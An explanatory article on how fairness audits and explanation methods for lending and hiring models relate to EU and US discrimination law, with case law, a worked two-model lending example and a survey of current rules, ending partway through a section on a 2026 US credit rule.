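# When a fairness law and an explanation method assume different ideas of fairness

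## Fairness audits, explanation methods and the assumptions they carry

A fairness audit evaluates a decision-making system, such as a model that scores loan applicants, against a standard of fair treatment. The standard may come from a discrimination statute, a regulator's rule or a company's own policy. Auditors count how often different groups receive a favourable decision, and many also use explanation methods, techniques for showing how an AI system arrives at its outputs. Every discrimination law is based on some view of what makes a decision unfair. So is any explanation method used to judge fairness, though its designers seldom state that view. If the two views differ, an auditor can apply the method correctly and still answer the wrong legal question.

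### Who commissions and performs an audit

*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) broadly describes an audit as a systematic, independent evaluation of evidence, usually to establish compliance with existing standards. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) proposes a narrower definition for AI, modelled on financial auditing. In its "criterion audit", an independent outsider checks a system against a public list of verifiable conditions, then decides whether it meets the requirements of a normative framework, such as a statute. The auditor does not choose the standard but has some choice of evidence, which can include the results of explanation methods.

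In everyday use, "audit" covers much more. Companies evaluate their own models before release, and government agencies inspect them. Journalists and campaign groups test systems from outside, often without access to the model. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) cites an external audit of facial analysis systems that found large differences in error rates between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a study of auditing in the EU, distinguishes five types of audit, including conformity assessments, regulatory inspections and audits by researchers and civil society.

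The company under audit often pays the auditor. Lam and colleagues accept this, as financial auditing does, if there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. Without those safeguards, they class it as self-assessment. An auditor may test the model directly or review tests that the company has run and documented. If the auditor only reviews documents, the company will usually have chosen the explanation method before the audit begins.

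New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit of automated tools for hiring and promotion, but the New York State Comptroller concluded in December 2025 that the city's enforcement was ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

Other audits come about by agreement. In 2020 two advocacy organisations, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, raised concerns with Upstart, an American lending platform. They feared that its model's use of data on applicants' education could lead to discriminatory outcomes, for instance for graduates of historically Black colleges. The three parties appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor, and the firm brought in machine-learning specialists and a statistician. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s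 Lending Model* (2024), the last of the monitor's four public reports, states that the monitor found no quantitative evidence that any variable in the model worked as a close stand-in for race, national origin, sex or age. However, the model approved Black applicants at a lower rate than white applicants, and the gap was wide enough to call for a search for a less discriminatory model.

Both findings concern the same model. US lawyers analyze the use of stand-ins under disparate treatment and unequal outcomes under disparate impact. The closest EU categories are direct and indirect discrimination.

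### Protected attributes, proxies and approval rates

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin, on which the law restricts differential treatment. A proxy is a feature that carries information about a protected attribute. The Upstart monitor looked only for close proxies, meaning variables that help predict repayment solely or largely because they correlate with a protected attribute. Relman Colfax's initial report on Upstart (2021) gives local geography as a common example. Residential segregation in the United States is so stark that a small-area variable may improve a credit model simply through its link to race. Many proxies are looser. Income, for example, carries some information about sex but also directly affects a borrower's ability to repay.

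An auditor has to know who belongs to which group to compare outcomes, but US creditors usually do not have that information outside mortgage lending. Relman Colfax's second report on Upstart (2021) explains that the monitor therefore estimated sex from first names, and race and national origin from surnames and location. A person with an estimated 50% probability of being Black and 50% probability of being white counted at half weight in each group.

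The monitor used these data to compute the adverse impact ratio, which is the approval rate of the protected group divided by that of the comparison group. If 40% of women and 50% of men are approved for a loan, the ratio is 0.8. The monitor treated a statistically significant ratio below 0.90 as a reason to look for an alternative model, though not as proof of a violation.

Demographic parity means that groups receive favourable decisions at equal rates, so the ratio of their rates is 1. It depends only on the decisions and ignores base rates, meaning how common the outcome the model predicts actually is in each group. In lending, the base rate is the share of each group that defaults or repays.

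### Why auditors turn to explanations

An approval ratio measures the size of a disparity but does not identify its source. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, analysed 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. A regression model that excluded sensitive attributes still produced a ratio of 0.67 for a marginalised subgroup. A neural network predicted default more accurately but produced a lower ratio of 0.58. An auditor will want to know which inputs produce the gap and whether the lender can justify relying on them. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) reports a consensus that fairness auditing needs such explanations as well as statistical checks.

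Lenders also have practical reasons to use explanation tools. US law requires them to send disclosures to certain applicants they refuse, and fair-lending practice has involved searching for less discriminatory models. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* examines how well commercial and open-source tools support that search. In the UK, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, found that 81% of those using AI employed some explainability method. Yet 46% of the firms using or planning to use AI reported only a partial understanding of the technology. These figures cover every use of AI, including fraud detection and customer support, so they do not measure how often firms use explanations to test for discrimination.

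The term "explanation method" has wide and narrow uses. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2024) takes it to include any mechanism that gives details or reasons to make a system's functioning clear or easy to understand. *Mapping the Potential of Explainable AI for Fairness Along the AI Lifecycle* (Deck, Schomäcker and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes explanations of a model's inner workings from a broader class that includes any information about the system, such as documentation of its training data. In the broad sense, even an approval ratio is an explanation. The dispute about audits mostly concerns explanations of the model itself.

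Feature attribution, the most familiar kind of explanation method, gives each input a score for its contribution to the model's output. If a loan applicant's credit score comes out 30 points below the average, an attribution method might assign 20 of those points to missed payments and 10 to the applicant's postcode. SHAP, a widely used example, divides a prediction among the inputs by Shapley values from game theory. The Bank of England found that 64% of the firms using AI used SHAP, while 72% used feature importance, a general ranking of a model's inputs. For a contrastive explanation, the auditor changes an input and checks whether the decision changes. A flip test changes only the protected attribute.

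Upstart's monitor, Relman Colfax, used surrogate models, which are simpler and easier to interpret than the original model. It trained them to predict applicants' race and national origin from Upstart's input variables. Guessing from the overall proportions of each group achieved an F1 score of 0.434, on a measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. The two main surrogates scored 0.495 and 0.480. Relman Colfax judged these gains too small to count the individual inputs as strong predictors of race. It also cautioned that a complex model can combine several innocuous inputs into a proxy, which the surrogates would not reveal.

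Deck and colleagues cite scholars who hold that audits do not need explanations, and add that judgements people make from explanations may mislead when the regulator is mainly concerned with how decisions are distributed across groups. Explanations are plainly unnecessary for a pure test of demographic parity, because the approval counts are enough. The case for explanations is stronger where legality also depends on how the lender reached its decisions or on its justification for them.

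### When the method and the law rest on different grounds

The normative grounding of a measurement is the ethical or legal reason for considering the measured property unfair. A high attribution score for sex is evidence of unfairness only when combined with the premise that credit decisions should not depend on sex. An approval ratio of 0.67 needs a different premise, for example that a lender must justify any practice that results in a much lower approval rate for one group than another.

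An unexamined premise can have large effects, as a well-known case from US health care shows. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, recall an algorithm that selected patients for additional care by predicting their future health costs. Less money had historically been spent on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. A closer measure of medical need would have raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. Attribution scores could have traced each cost prediction back to its inputs, but they would not have shown whether cost was the right thing to predict.

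Deck and colleagues warn that auditors may misuse an explanation method if its implicit normative assumptions differ from those of the regulation. For instance, an auditor might pass a lending model under a rule about unequal outcomes because its attribution score for sex is near zero, even though that score measures the model's use of one input and not who gets the loans.

The warning comes from a systematic literature review. Deck and colleagues searched the Scopus database and a preprint server for work from 2016 onwards, which yielded 1,003 records as of September 2022. They screened these down to 122 articles, then followed citations backwards and forwards until they had 175. They coded individual claims in these articles and grouped them into seven types. The broadest is that explanations help to achieve fairness in general. Three concern formal fairness, meaning fairness by a mathematical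 criterion: that explanations let people report on it, trace the sources of unfairness, and reduce that unfairness. The other three are that explanations inform human judgements of fairness, improve perceptions of fairness, and help people build their own notions of fairness into a system.

Deck and colleagues find that many claims about explanation and fairness are vague and simplistic. Some articles treat explanation as a precondition of fairness, or even a guarantee of it, without specifying which kind of fairness they mean or for whom. Many claims also lack normative grounding, because they count any reliance on a sensitive feature as unfair without giving a reason.

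The remaining fault is that some articles make claims their methods can't support, treating a low attribution score for a protected attribute as a guarantee of demographic parity. A model can ignore the attribute and still produce very unequal approval rates, because other features may carry the same information (redundant encoding). A high score does not rule parity out either, since a lender may have to use the attribute deliberately to reach parity where base rates differ.

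The three criticisms are not equally well supported. The inference to demographic parity fails mathematically, which a single counterexample is enough to prove. The warning about audits is an argument based on a survey of articles, which did not observe auditors working under a particular law. The 175 articles also cannot show how common optimism about explanations is among researchers in general, because the survey included only articles that made explicit claims about explanations and fairness.

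### Two lending models

A small invented example shows the difference between the two kinds of test. Two groups of equal size, group 0 and group 1, apply for loans, and group membership is the protected attribute. Applicants live in one of two postcodes: 20% of group 0 and 80% of group 1 live in Z=1, and everyone else lives in Z=0. In each group and each postcode, 60% of applicants have a rent-payment record (R=1), so the record gives no information about an applicant's group or postcode.

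The postcode is a proxy for group membership, because 80% of applicants who live in Z=1 belong to group 1. Deleting the group field from the lender's data would not remove this information.

The lender considers two models:

- Model A approves everyone in postcode Z=0 and nobody else.
- Model B approves everyone in postcode Z=0, and also approves group-1 applicants in Z=1 who have a rent-payment record.

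With 1,000 applicants in each group, the decisions fall as follows.

| Applicants | Number in group 0 | Number in group 1 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Z=0, with or without a rent record | 800 | 200 | Approves all | Approves all |
| Z=1, with a rent record | 120 | 480 | Refuses all | Approves group 1, refuses group 0 |
| Z=1, without a rent record | 80 | 320 | Refuses all | Refuses all |
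| Approval rate under Model A | 80% | 20% | | |
| Approval rate under Model B | 80% | 68% | | |

The 68% is the 20% of group 1 who live in Z=0 plus 60% of the 80% who live in Z=1, or 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.68. The adverse impact ratio is therefore 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 for Model A and 0.68/0.80 = 0.85 for Model B. The outcome gap, the difference between the two groups' approval rates, is 60 percentage points under Model A and 12 under Model B.

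Model A ignores group membership, much as the regression model in Alcarva's study excluded sensitive attributes. Model B uses group membership, and among applicants in Z=1 with a rent-payment record, it approves the 480 in group 1 and refuses the 120 in group 0. The example contains no default rates, so it does not show whether the postcode or the rent record predicts repayment, or whether the lender could justify using either.

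## Legal tests of discrimination and the ideas of equality behind them

Whether Model A or Model B is lawful depends on which groups the law protects, why the lender uses the postcode, and whether a European or an American court hears the claim. In the EU, a court has to classify the case as direct or indirect discrimination, because the lender's defence depends on which it is. Direct discrimination is unlawful apart from a few exceptions in the legislation, but a lender may justify indirect discrimination by showing that its rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

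### Protected characteristics and the reach of EU law

EU discrimination law rests mainly on four directives, which set minimum standards that member states must put into national law. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) describes how protection varies by sector. It is widest in employment, where the directives cover racial or ethnic origin, sex, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. For goods and services, which include loans, they cover only racial or ethnic origin and sex. The directives do not cover socio-economic background, so a lender does not breach them merely by turning away poorer applicants.

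This scheme handles combinations of characteristics poorly. In *Parris*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) found no combined discrimination on grounds of age and sexual orientation where the claimant could not prove discrimination on each ground separately. An audit may therefore find a severe disadvantage for women from one ethnic minority that fits no clear legal category.

For the lending example, suppose that group 1 is an ethnic minority. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 then applies to both models.

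National courts decide these cases. They can ask the CJEU how to interpret a directive, but they apply its answer to the facts themselves, so the CJEU's leading judgments often set conditions instead of giving a verdict.

### Treatment "on grounds of" a protected characteristic

Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation, on grounds of a protected characteristic. The clearest case is a decision that explicitly uses the characteristic. A rule that applies equally to everyone usually falls outside the definition, even if its effects are very unequal. In the CJEU's *Kalliri* (2017), a Greek police school admitted only candidates at least 1.70 m tall and turned away Maria-Eleni Kalliri, who was 1.68 m. The Court ruled out direct discrimination because the height rule was the same for men and women.

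The CJEU treats the use of a proxy as the use of a protected characteristic when the two are "inseparably linked". In *Dekker*, it held that an employer who refused to hire a woman because she was pregnant had directly discriminated on grounds of sex, since only women can be refused for that reason. Looser links have failed this test. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a credit institution demanded extra proof of identity from customers born outside the EU and its close trading partners, and the Court found no direct discrimination. According to a summary by ERA, a training academy for European lawyers, the Court reasoned that country of birth alone does not establish ethnic origin because a country may contain several ethnic groups.

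A looser proxy can still amount to direct discrimination if the decision-maker chose it because of the people it picks out. The CJEU's *CHEZ* judgment (2015) concerned a Bulgarian electricity company that placed meters six to seven metres above the ground in districts with mainly Roma residents, but below two metres elsewhere. The company said it was preventing tampering. The Court held that the practice would be direct discrimination if the company had introduced or kept it for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most residents, even though some residents were not Roma. The directive also protected the complainant, Anelia Nikolova, who ran a business in the district and was not Roma.

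In December 2025, the CJEU ruled on another case about neighbourhoods, *Slagelse*. Danish law requires a reduction in public family housing in certain deprived areas where "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants" have exceeded 50% of residents for five years. Tenants who faced losing their homes sued. According to EU Law Analysis (2026), the Danish court asked whether the criterion distinguished people by ethnic origin, and whether any discrimination was direct or indirect. The Advocate General, who advises the CJEU, had concluded that it was direct, but the CJEU left the question to the Danish court. The CJEU's press release, *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), explains that nationality or country of birth is not enough to establish ethnic origin, but that a criterion covering several ethnic groups can still be inseparably linked to it. The law's preparatory documents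 may help to show the link.

Under *CHEZ* and *Slagelse*, an auditor cannot tell from a correlation coefficient alone whether a rule is direct or indirect discrimination. The same postcode rule may be either, depending on why the lender adopted it, and the evidence of the lender's reasons may be in emails and design documents rather than the model.

### Disadvantage and the choice of comparator

A claim of indirect discrimination starts from a rule that looks neutral but puts a protected group at a "particular disadvantage". In *CHEZ*, the CJEU held that the rule must disadvantage far more people with the protected characteristic than people without it, but that the inequality need not be serious or obvious. It set no percentage. In *Kalliri*, the Court relied on the Greek court's finding that many more women than men are shorter than 1.70 m.

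The European Court of Justice has sometimes found statistics unpersuasive. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues cite *Seymour-Smith*, a case about a rule that gave compensation for dismissal only to employees with two years' service. In that case, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the requirement, so the women's rate was 0.89 times the men's. The Court thought that these figures did not, on their face, show that a considerably smaller percentage of women than men met it.

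Every such comparison needs a comparator, the real or hypothetical person or group against whom the court measures the treatment. The choice of comparator can decide the case. When an employer bans visible religious symbols, a court that compares religious with non-religious staff will find that many religious employees lose nothing. If it instead compares employees whose religion requires particular clothing with everyone else, it will find that the ban burdens only the former.

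The neighbourhood cases show how the CJEU has chosen whom to compare. In *CHEZ*, it treated all customers of the same distributor within an urban area as being in a comparable situation, whichever district they lived in. In *Slagelse*, it compared the areas under the Danish law with others that had similar social and economic problems but fewer residents of non-Western origin. *CJEU Case C-417/23 / Judgment* (2025), the EU fundamental rights agency's (FRA) record of *Slagelse*, gives two conditions for finding discrimination. The law must be based on the ethnic origin of most inhabitants, and all inhabitants must fare worse than those of comparable areas. A greater risk of losing their leases could count as faring worse.

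Atalay (2026), in *When Context Disappears*, criticises the Court for considering the risk of eviction separately from the stigma of the official labels. In Atalay's view, the stigma made it politically possible to sell off the housing. An auditor who compares only lease terminations, or only loan refusals, may miss part of the harm in the same way.

### The prima facie case and the burden of proof

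A claimant need only establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. This is called a prima facie case, and it shifts the burden of proof to the respondent. Statistics may help but are not required.

In *CHEZ*, the CJEU listed facts that the Bulgarian court could consider. The company mounted meters high up only in districts known to be mainly Roma. It had said in other proceedings that Roma were responsible for most of the tampering, but when the court asked for evidence of tampering, it produced none and said the tampering was common knowledge. It had also applied the practice to every resident for nearly 25 years, regardless of their individual conduct. If these facts raised a presumption of discrimination, the company had to prove that its practice rested exclusively on objective factors unrelated to ethnic origin.

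An algorithmic case can begin in a similar way. In 2022, a Dutch student complained that her university's exam-monitoring software often failed to recognise her face, apparently because of her dark skin. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues report that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considered her experience alongside published research on facial recognition and found a prima facie case of indirect race discrimination. She did not need to explain how the software worked, and the university then had to prove that it had not broken the law.

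She knew, however, that something had gone wrong, whereas rejected loan applicants rarely see how a lender treats others. CJEU case law allows a court to consider a respondent's refusal to disclose information, but that helps only people who suspect discrimination strongly enough to sue.

### Objective justification and proportionality

The CJEU developed the justification test in *Bilka-Kaufhaus v Webers Von Hartz* (1986). A German department store excluded part-time employees from its occupational pension scheme, and far more women than men worked part-time. The exclusion could still be lawful if the store showed that its measures met a "real need" of the business, were appropriate for achieving its objectives and were necessary to that end.

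*Kalliri* shows how demanding those conditions can be. The Greek government argued that police work requires physical strength. The CJEU accepted an effective police force as a legitimate aim but doubted the rest of the argument, because some police duties, such as directing traffic, require little strength, and short people may be strong. The school could also test candidates' physical ability directly, which would disadvantage women less. The CJEU therefore found the rule unjustified, subject to the Greek court's own assessment.

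In *Slagelse* the Court added that a government must pursue its aim consistently. If the Danish law is meant to promote social cohesion, the national court must consider why the law does not apply to equally deprived areas with fewer residents of non-Western origin.

Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues think that a court might accept a predictive model's accuracy as sufficient justification, but they give reasons for caution. Accuracy on a test set may not carry over to real use, and it is a poor measure when the recorded outcomes are biased. A hiring model that accurately reproduces past managers' choices may be bad at finding good employees.

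### Disparate treatment and disparate impact in US law

US law also has two main doctrines. One, disparate treatment, covers intentional discrimination. Employers seldom admit to it, so courts have developed ways to infer it from circumstances. The textbook chapter *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* describes a common procedure in employment cases. A rejected candidate must first show that she belongs to a protected class and was qualified, and that the job stayed open or went to someone outside that class. The employer must then offer a legitimate reason for rejecting her, and if it does, she must prove that the reason is a pretext.

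Disparate impact covers practices that have a disproportionate effect on a protected group, even without intent to discriminate. It originated in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a Supreme Court case about an employer that introduced aptitude tests for promotion on the day the federal ban on employment discrimination took effect. Black employees did worse on the tests, and the Court linked this gap to unequal schooling. Congress wrote the doctrine into employment law in 1991.

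A claimant must first show a disproportionate difference in selection rates and identify the practice that caused it. The employer can defend the practice as a business necessity, for instance by showing that a hiring test measures ability to do the job. If the defence succeeds, the claimant can still win by identifying an alternative that would meet the employer's needs with a less discriminatory effect, which is difficult for someone without inside knowledge of the business. In lending, a 2026 change to federal credit rules affects whether claimants can use this doctrine.

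Auditors often reduce disparate impact to the four-fifths rule, under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies issued in 1978 to help them decide which employers to examine more closely. The guidelines are not law, and courts can depart from them. A practice may be lawful with a ratio below 0.80 if it is justified, or unlawful even with a higher ratio.

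Xiang and Raji (2019), in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions*, find that machine-learning researchers often use these legal terms with changed meanings. Many papers equate disparate treatment with any use of a protected attribute, which leaves out intent. Many also equate disparate impact with any difference in outcomes, though showing a difference is only the first step of a claim.

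### Why the European and American categories do not match

Direct and indirect discrimination in EU law are not equivalent to disparate treatment and disparate impact in US law, mainly because of how the law treats intent. EU law does not require moral wrongdoing for direct discrimination, so a well-meaning lender can commit it by using a proxy that is inseparable from sex. An American claimant alleging disparate treatment has to show discriminatory intent. Xiang and Raji point out that an algorithm cannot have intentions, so the claim has to concern the intentions of the people who built or used it. A protected attribute in the code may be evidence of what they intended.

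Disparate treatment requires intent, but not hostility. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because no Black candidates would have been promoted and the city wanted to avoid a racially unequal outcome. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was disparate treatment, because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact.

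The defences also differ. A US employer accused of disparate treatment offers a legitimate reason for its decision to deny that race or sex was the reason. A European respondent who pleads objective justification admits that its rule disadvantages a group but defends the rule anyway. The burden of proof about alternatives differs as well. In the US, the claimant has to find a less discriminatory alternative. Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023) explain in *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* that in the EU, the party claiming a justification must prove it, including the absence of other means.

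An audit report whose only conclusion is "no disparate treatment found" gives a European lender little protection, because the auditors may have looked for intent without checking whether an input was inseparable from a protected characteristic.

### Formal and substantive equality

Formal equality means treating like cases alike. On this view, a decision-maker should ignore protected characteristics, and the ban on direct discrimination largely enforces that principle. The Greek height rule satisfied formal equality in the narrow sense that every candidate had to meet the same height requirement.

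Substantive equality takes account of people's unequal starting points. It can require a decision-maker to change a uniform rule that turns an existing difference into a disadvantage. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues give the example of an employer that sets new employees' pay according to their previous salaries. The formula is the same for everyone, but women who were underpaid in their last job will be underpaid again. The prohibition of indirect discrimination covers such practices unless the decision-maker can justify them.

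Some CJEU cases are hard to explain without this reasoning, though the court does not always use it. In *YS v NK*, an austerity measure reduced certain large pensions, and most of those affected were men. The Advocate General saw little reason for concern, because more men had large pensions as a result of earning more and holding more senior posts, and the cut did not make that inequality worse. A comparison of only the numbers of men and women affected would have left out this context.

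American lawyers draw a similar contrast between anti-classification, which forbids sorting people by protected attributes, and anti-subordination, which aims to dismantle hierarchies between groups and may require treating those groups differently. Xiang and Raji note that US law protects people symmetrically on race and sex, and that white men have brought many of the landmark cases. A fairness method designed to help a minority may therefore supply evidence for a majority claimant.

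Neither principle fully determines who counts as alike. Whether two loan applicants with the same income but different postcodes are alike depends on whether the postcode is irrelevant or a legitimate sign of risk. Someone has to make that judgement before anyone can measure equal treatment.

### Bias-preserving and bias-transforming metrics

Fairness metrics also contain such judgements. *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021), by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, divides metrics into bias-preserving and bias-transforming ones by how they deal with inequality already present in the data. A model that predicts the recorded outcomes perfectly will always satisfy a bias-preserving metric but may not satisfy a bias-transforming one.

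Equalised odds is a bias-preserving metric. The share of borrowers wrongly refused, among those who would repay, must be the same in each group, and so must the share wrongly approved among those who would not. Suppose that 90% of one group and 70% of another repay their loans, and that a lender predicts every case correctly. The lender makes no errors in either group, so it satisfies equalised odds while approving 90% of one group and 70% of the other. If the repayment gap results from past discrimination, using the metric means treating that gap as a fair baseline. Demographic parity is bias-transforming because it requires equal approval rates even when recorded repayment rates differ.

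Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue that EU law aims at substantive equality and that bias-transforming metrics serve this aim better. They do not regard bias-preserving metrics as unlawful in themselves, but a company that uses one to make decisions about individuals may have to justify the resulting disparity.

The division clarifies the assumptions behind a metric, but it doesn't determine which choice is lawful. A lender could achieve demographic parity by refusing everybody. It could also set a lower threshold for one ethnic group, which risks direct discrimination against the others. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues add that the CJEU generally objects to levelling down. In *Milkova*, the court held that the disadvantaged group should receive the advantages of the favoured group until the decision-maker restores equal treatment by other means.

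### Why a metric cannot replace the legal test

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had earlier argued in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) that no fixed metric can capture EU discrimination law. Legislators wrote the directives in general terms so that courts in different countries could adapt them. Judges decide case by case which groups to compare, how much disadvantage is too much and what evidence to admit. Wachter and colleagues call this approach "contextual equality" and regard its flexibility as mostly desirable, but they warn that without a standard, a company can choose whichever metric makes its model look best.

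They propose a common baseline for evidence, conditional demographic disparity, and leave the interpretation to judges. It compares outcomes between groups after dividing people into categories that might legitimately explain a difference. A university, for example, might compare men's and women's admission rates within each course, because some courses are harder to get into. The lending models show how much depends on the categories:

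| Applicants compared | Model A, group 0 | Model A, group 1 | Model B, group 0 | Model B, group 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All applicants | 80% approved | 20% approved | 80% approved | 68% approved |
| Postcode Z=0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Postcode Z=1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Z=1 with a rent record | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Among all applicants, Model A looks far worse than Model B. Within each postcode, Model A shows no disparity, and the only remaining gap is in Model B, where it disadvantages group 0. Comparing applicants within postcodes assumes that postcode is a legitimate reason for refusing a loan, which the lender would have to prove in court.

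Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues applied demographic parity and conditional demographic disparity to three standard datasets. The same bias-reduction algorithm performed differently on each, and they concluded that legal fairness depends on the case and the justification offered. Their conclusion agrees with Wachter and colleagues' argument, though three datasets are a small sample.

### Can a proxy in an algorithm be direct discrimination?

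Most legal scholars have treated algorithmic bias as indirect discrimination. *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth, 2022) argues that this focus is legally flawed and that some common forms of algorithmic bias may be direct discrimination. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) develops this argument for proxies and stresses its main consequence, which is that direct discrimination generally cannot be objectively justified. If the argument is right, a lender could not defend such a proxy by showing that it makes predictions more accurate.

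Their best examples are proxies linked almost by definition to a protected characteristic. Amazon developed a recruitment algorithm that marked down CVs mentioning a women's chess team or a women's college. Amazon says it never used the system. If it had used it in the EU, it would have struggled to call attendance at a women's college a neutral criterion, because attendance is linked to sex about as closely as pregnancy was in *Dekker*.

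Campbell and Smith (2022), in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, argue by contrast that direct discrimination requires a decision-maker who regards the protected characteristic as a reason in favour of the adverse treatment. On this account, the use of many learned proxies would not be direct discrimination. A lender that lets a model find patterns in repayment data may never have regarded anyone's ethnicity as a reason to refuse a loan, and it is doubtful that the model can regard anything as a reason.

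The existing cases also limit the argument. Height is strongly related to sex, yet in *Kalliri* the Court treated a height rule as indirect discrimination. In *Jyske Finans*, it found neither direct nor indirect discrimination in a rule based on country of birth, although country of birth partly indicates ethnic origin. If every strong correlation made a rule directly discriminatory, lenders could no longer justify useful predictors such as income, and indirect discrimination would hardly exist as a separate category.

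The dispute is therefore about what makes a learned pattern the ground of a decision. For women's colleges, the argument for direct discrimination is strong whatever the developer intended. It is much weaker for a postcode with a mixed population, unless someone chose or kept that postcode because of who lives there. The CJEU cases discussed here all concern rules that people wrote, so they do not settle how the law treats a proxy that a model found in the data and nobody chose.

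### Classifying Models A and B

Model A most naturally raises a question of indirect discrimination. It refuses 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0, a far larger difference than the one in *Seymour-Smith*, so the lender would have to justify the postcode rule. Limiting defaults is a legitimate aim, but the lender would need evidence that the postcode predicts repayment and that a less harmful rule would not achieve the same aim. An applicant could argue that the lender might use their rent-payment record instead of judging them by their neighbourhood, much as the Greek police could have tested candidates' fitness. Without repayment data, we can't tell whether the lender's justification would succeed.

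The classification changes if the lender singled out Z=1 because most of its residents belong to group 1. Under *CHEZ* that would be direct discrimination, and the 200 group-0 applicants who live there could complain as well. An American court could call the same conduct disparate treatment. Redlining, in which US banks restricted credit in Black neighbourhoods and cited risk as the reason, is a long-standing precedent. Without proof of intent, Model A's approval ratio of 0.25 would support the first step of a disparate impact claim where the law allows one, and the lender could answer with a business justification.

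Model B treats group 0 less favourably on a protected ground. It refuses 120 applicants from group 0 who have a rent record, yet approves 480 applicants from group 1 in the same postcode who are otherwise the same. Group 0's higher overall approval rate is no defence, because each of the 120 can compare herself with someone in group 1 who got the loan.

The lender might defend Model B as positive action, measures to compensate for disadvantages linked to ethnic origin. EU law permits such measures but does not require them, and the CJEU has accepted only flexible quotas in employment, rejecting automatic ones. Model B gives preference automatically, which makes this defence doubtful. In the US, *Ricci* poses a similar obstacle, though some scholars read it narrowly because the firefighters had spent time and money preparing for the exam.

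Model B does not rule out group 1's claim either. Its ratio of 0.85 passes the four-fifths rule but is below the 0.90 threshold that Upstart's monitor used.

Repairing Model B is awkward. If the lender levels up by approving the 120 refused applicants, the model no longer uses group membership, but group 0's approval rate rises to 92% while group 1's stays at 68%. The ratio of group 1's approval rate to group 0's falls from 0.85 to 0.74, below the four-fifths threshold, and the gap between the rates doubles from 12 to 24 percentage points. If the lender levels down by refusing the 480 group-1 applicants, it returns to Model A.

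## What current rules ask regulated firms to show

A lender choosing between Models A and B has to satisfy regulators as well as courts. Some rules require firms to measure outcomes or check for bias. Others forbid firms from using a protected attribute or require them to explain individual decisions. Only some of these rules specify a fairness standard.

| Rule | What a firm must do or show | Source of the fairness standard |
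|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Publish selection ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity | None in the law; employment discrimination law supplies it |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as its regulator now reads it | Avoid intentional discrimination, including through proxies | The Act's own prohibition |
| US Fair Housing Act, for mortgages | Avoid intentional discrimination and justify practices with unequal effects | The Act's own prohibition |
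| US duty to explain credit refusals | Give the applicant the main reasons | None |
| EU AI Act | Check for bias and explain certain decisions | Borrowed from EU discrimination law |
| Colorado's AI law from January 2027 | Provide notice, an explanation and human review | None in these duties; other discrimination laws supply it |

None of these rules requires equal outcomes. New York City's comes closest, because it at least requires employers to publish the ratios.

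### Outcome ratios in New York City

Local Law 144 covers automated tools that largely determine whom an employer hires or promotes. An independent auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest rate. If the tool scores candidates, the auditor instead uses the share of each category that scores above the median. The employer must publish a summary of the results and may not use the tool if the last audit is more than a year old.

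For example, the combined categories can reveal a disadvantage for Black women that separate figures for sex and race would hide. EU law handles such cases poorly, as *Parris* showed.

Suppose Models A and B selected job candidates instead of borrowers, and groups 0 and 1 were ethnic categories. The employer would publish a ratio of 0.25 for Model A or 0.85 for Model B. Local Law 144 would allow either model, because the law sets no minimum ratio and does not require an employer to act on a low one. A rejected candidate could still cite the ratio in a claim under employment discrimination law. The auditor does not have to explain the ratio, so the summary need not mention Model A's postcode rule or Model B's use of group membership.

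### The 2026 US credit rule

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 at first prohibited lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and some other grounds in 1976. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, implements the Act through Regulation B. For decades, Regulation B recognised an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April and in force since 21 July, deletes that test and adds a statement that the Act does not provide for one.

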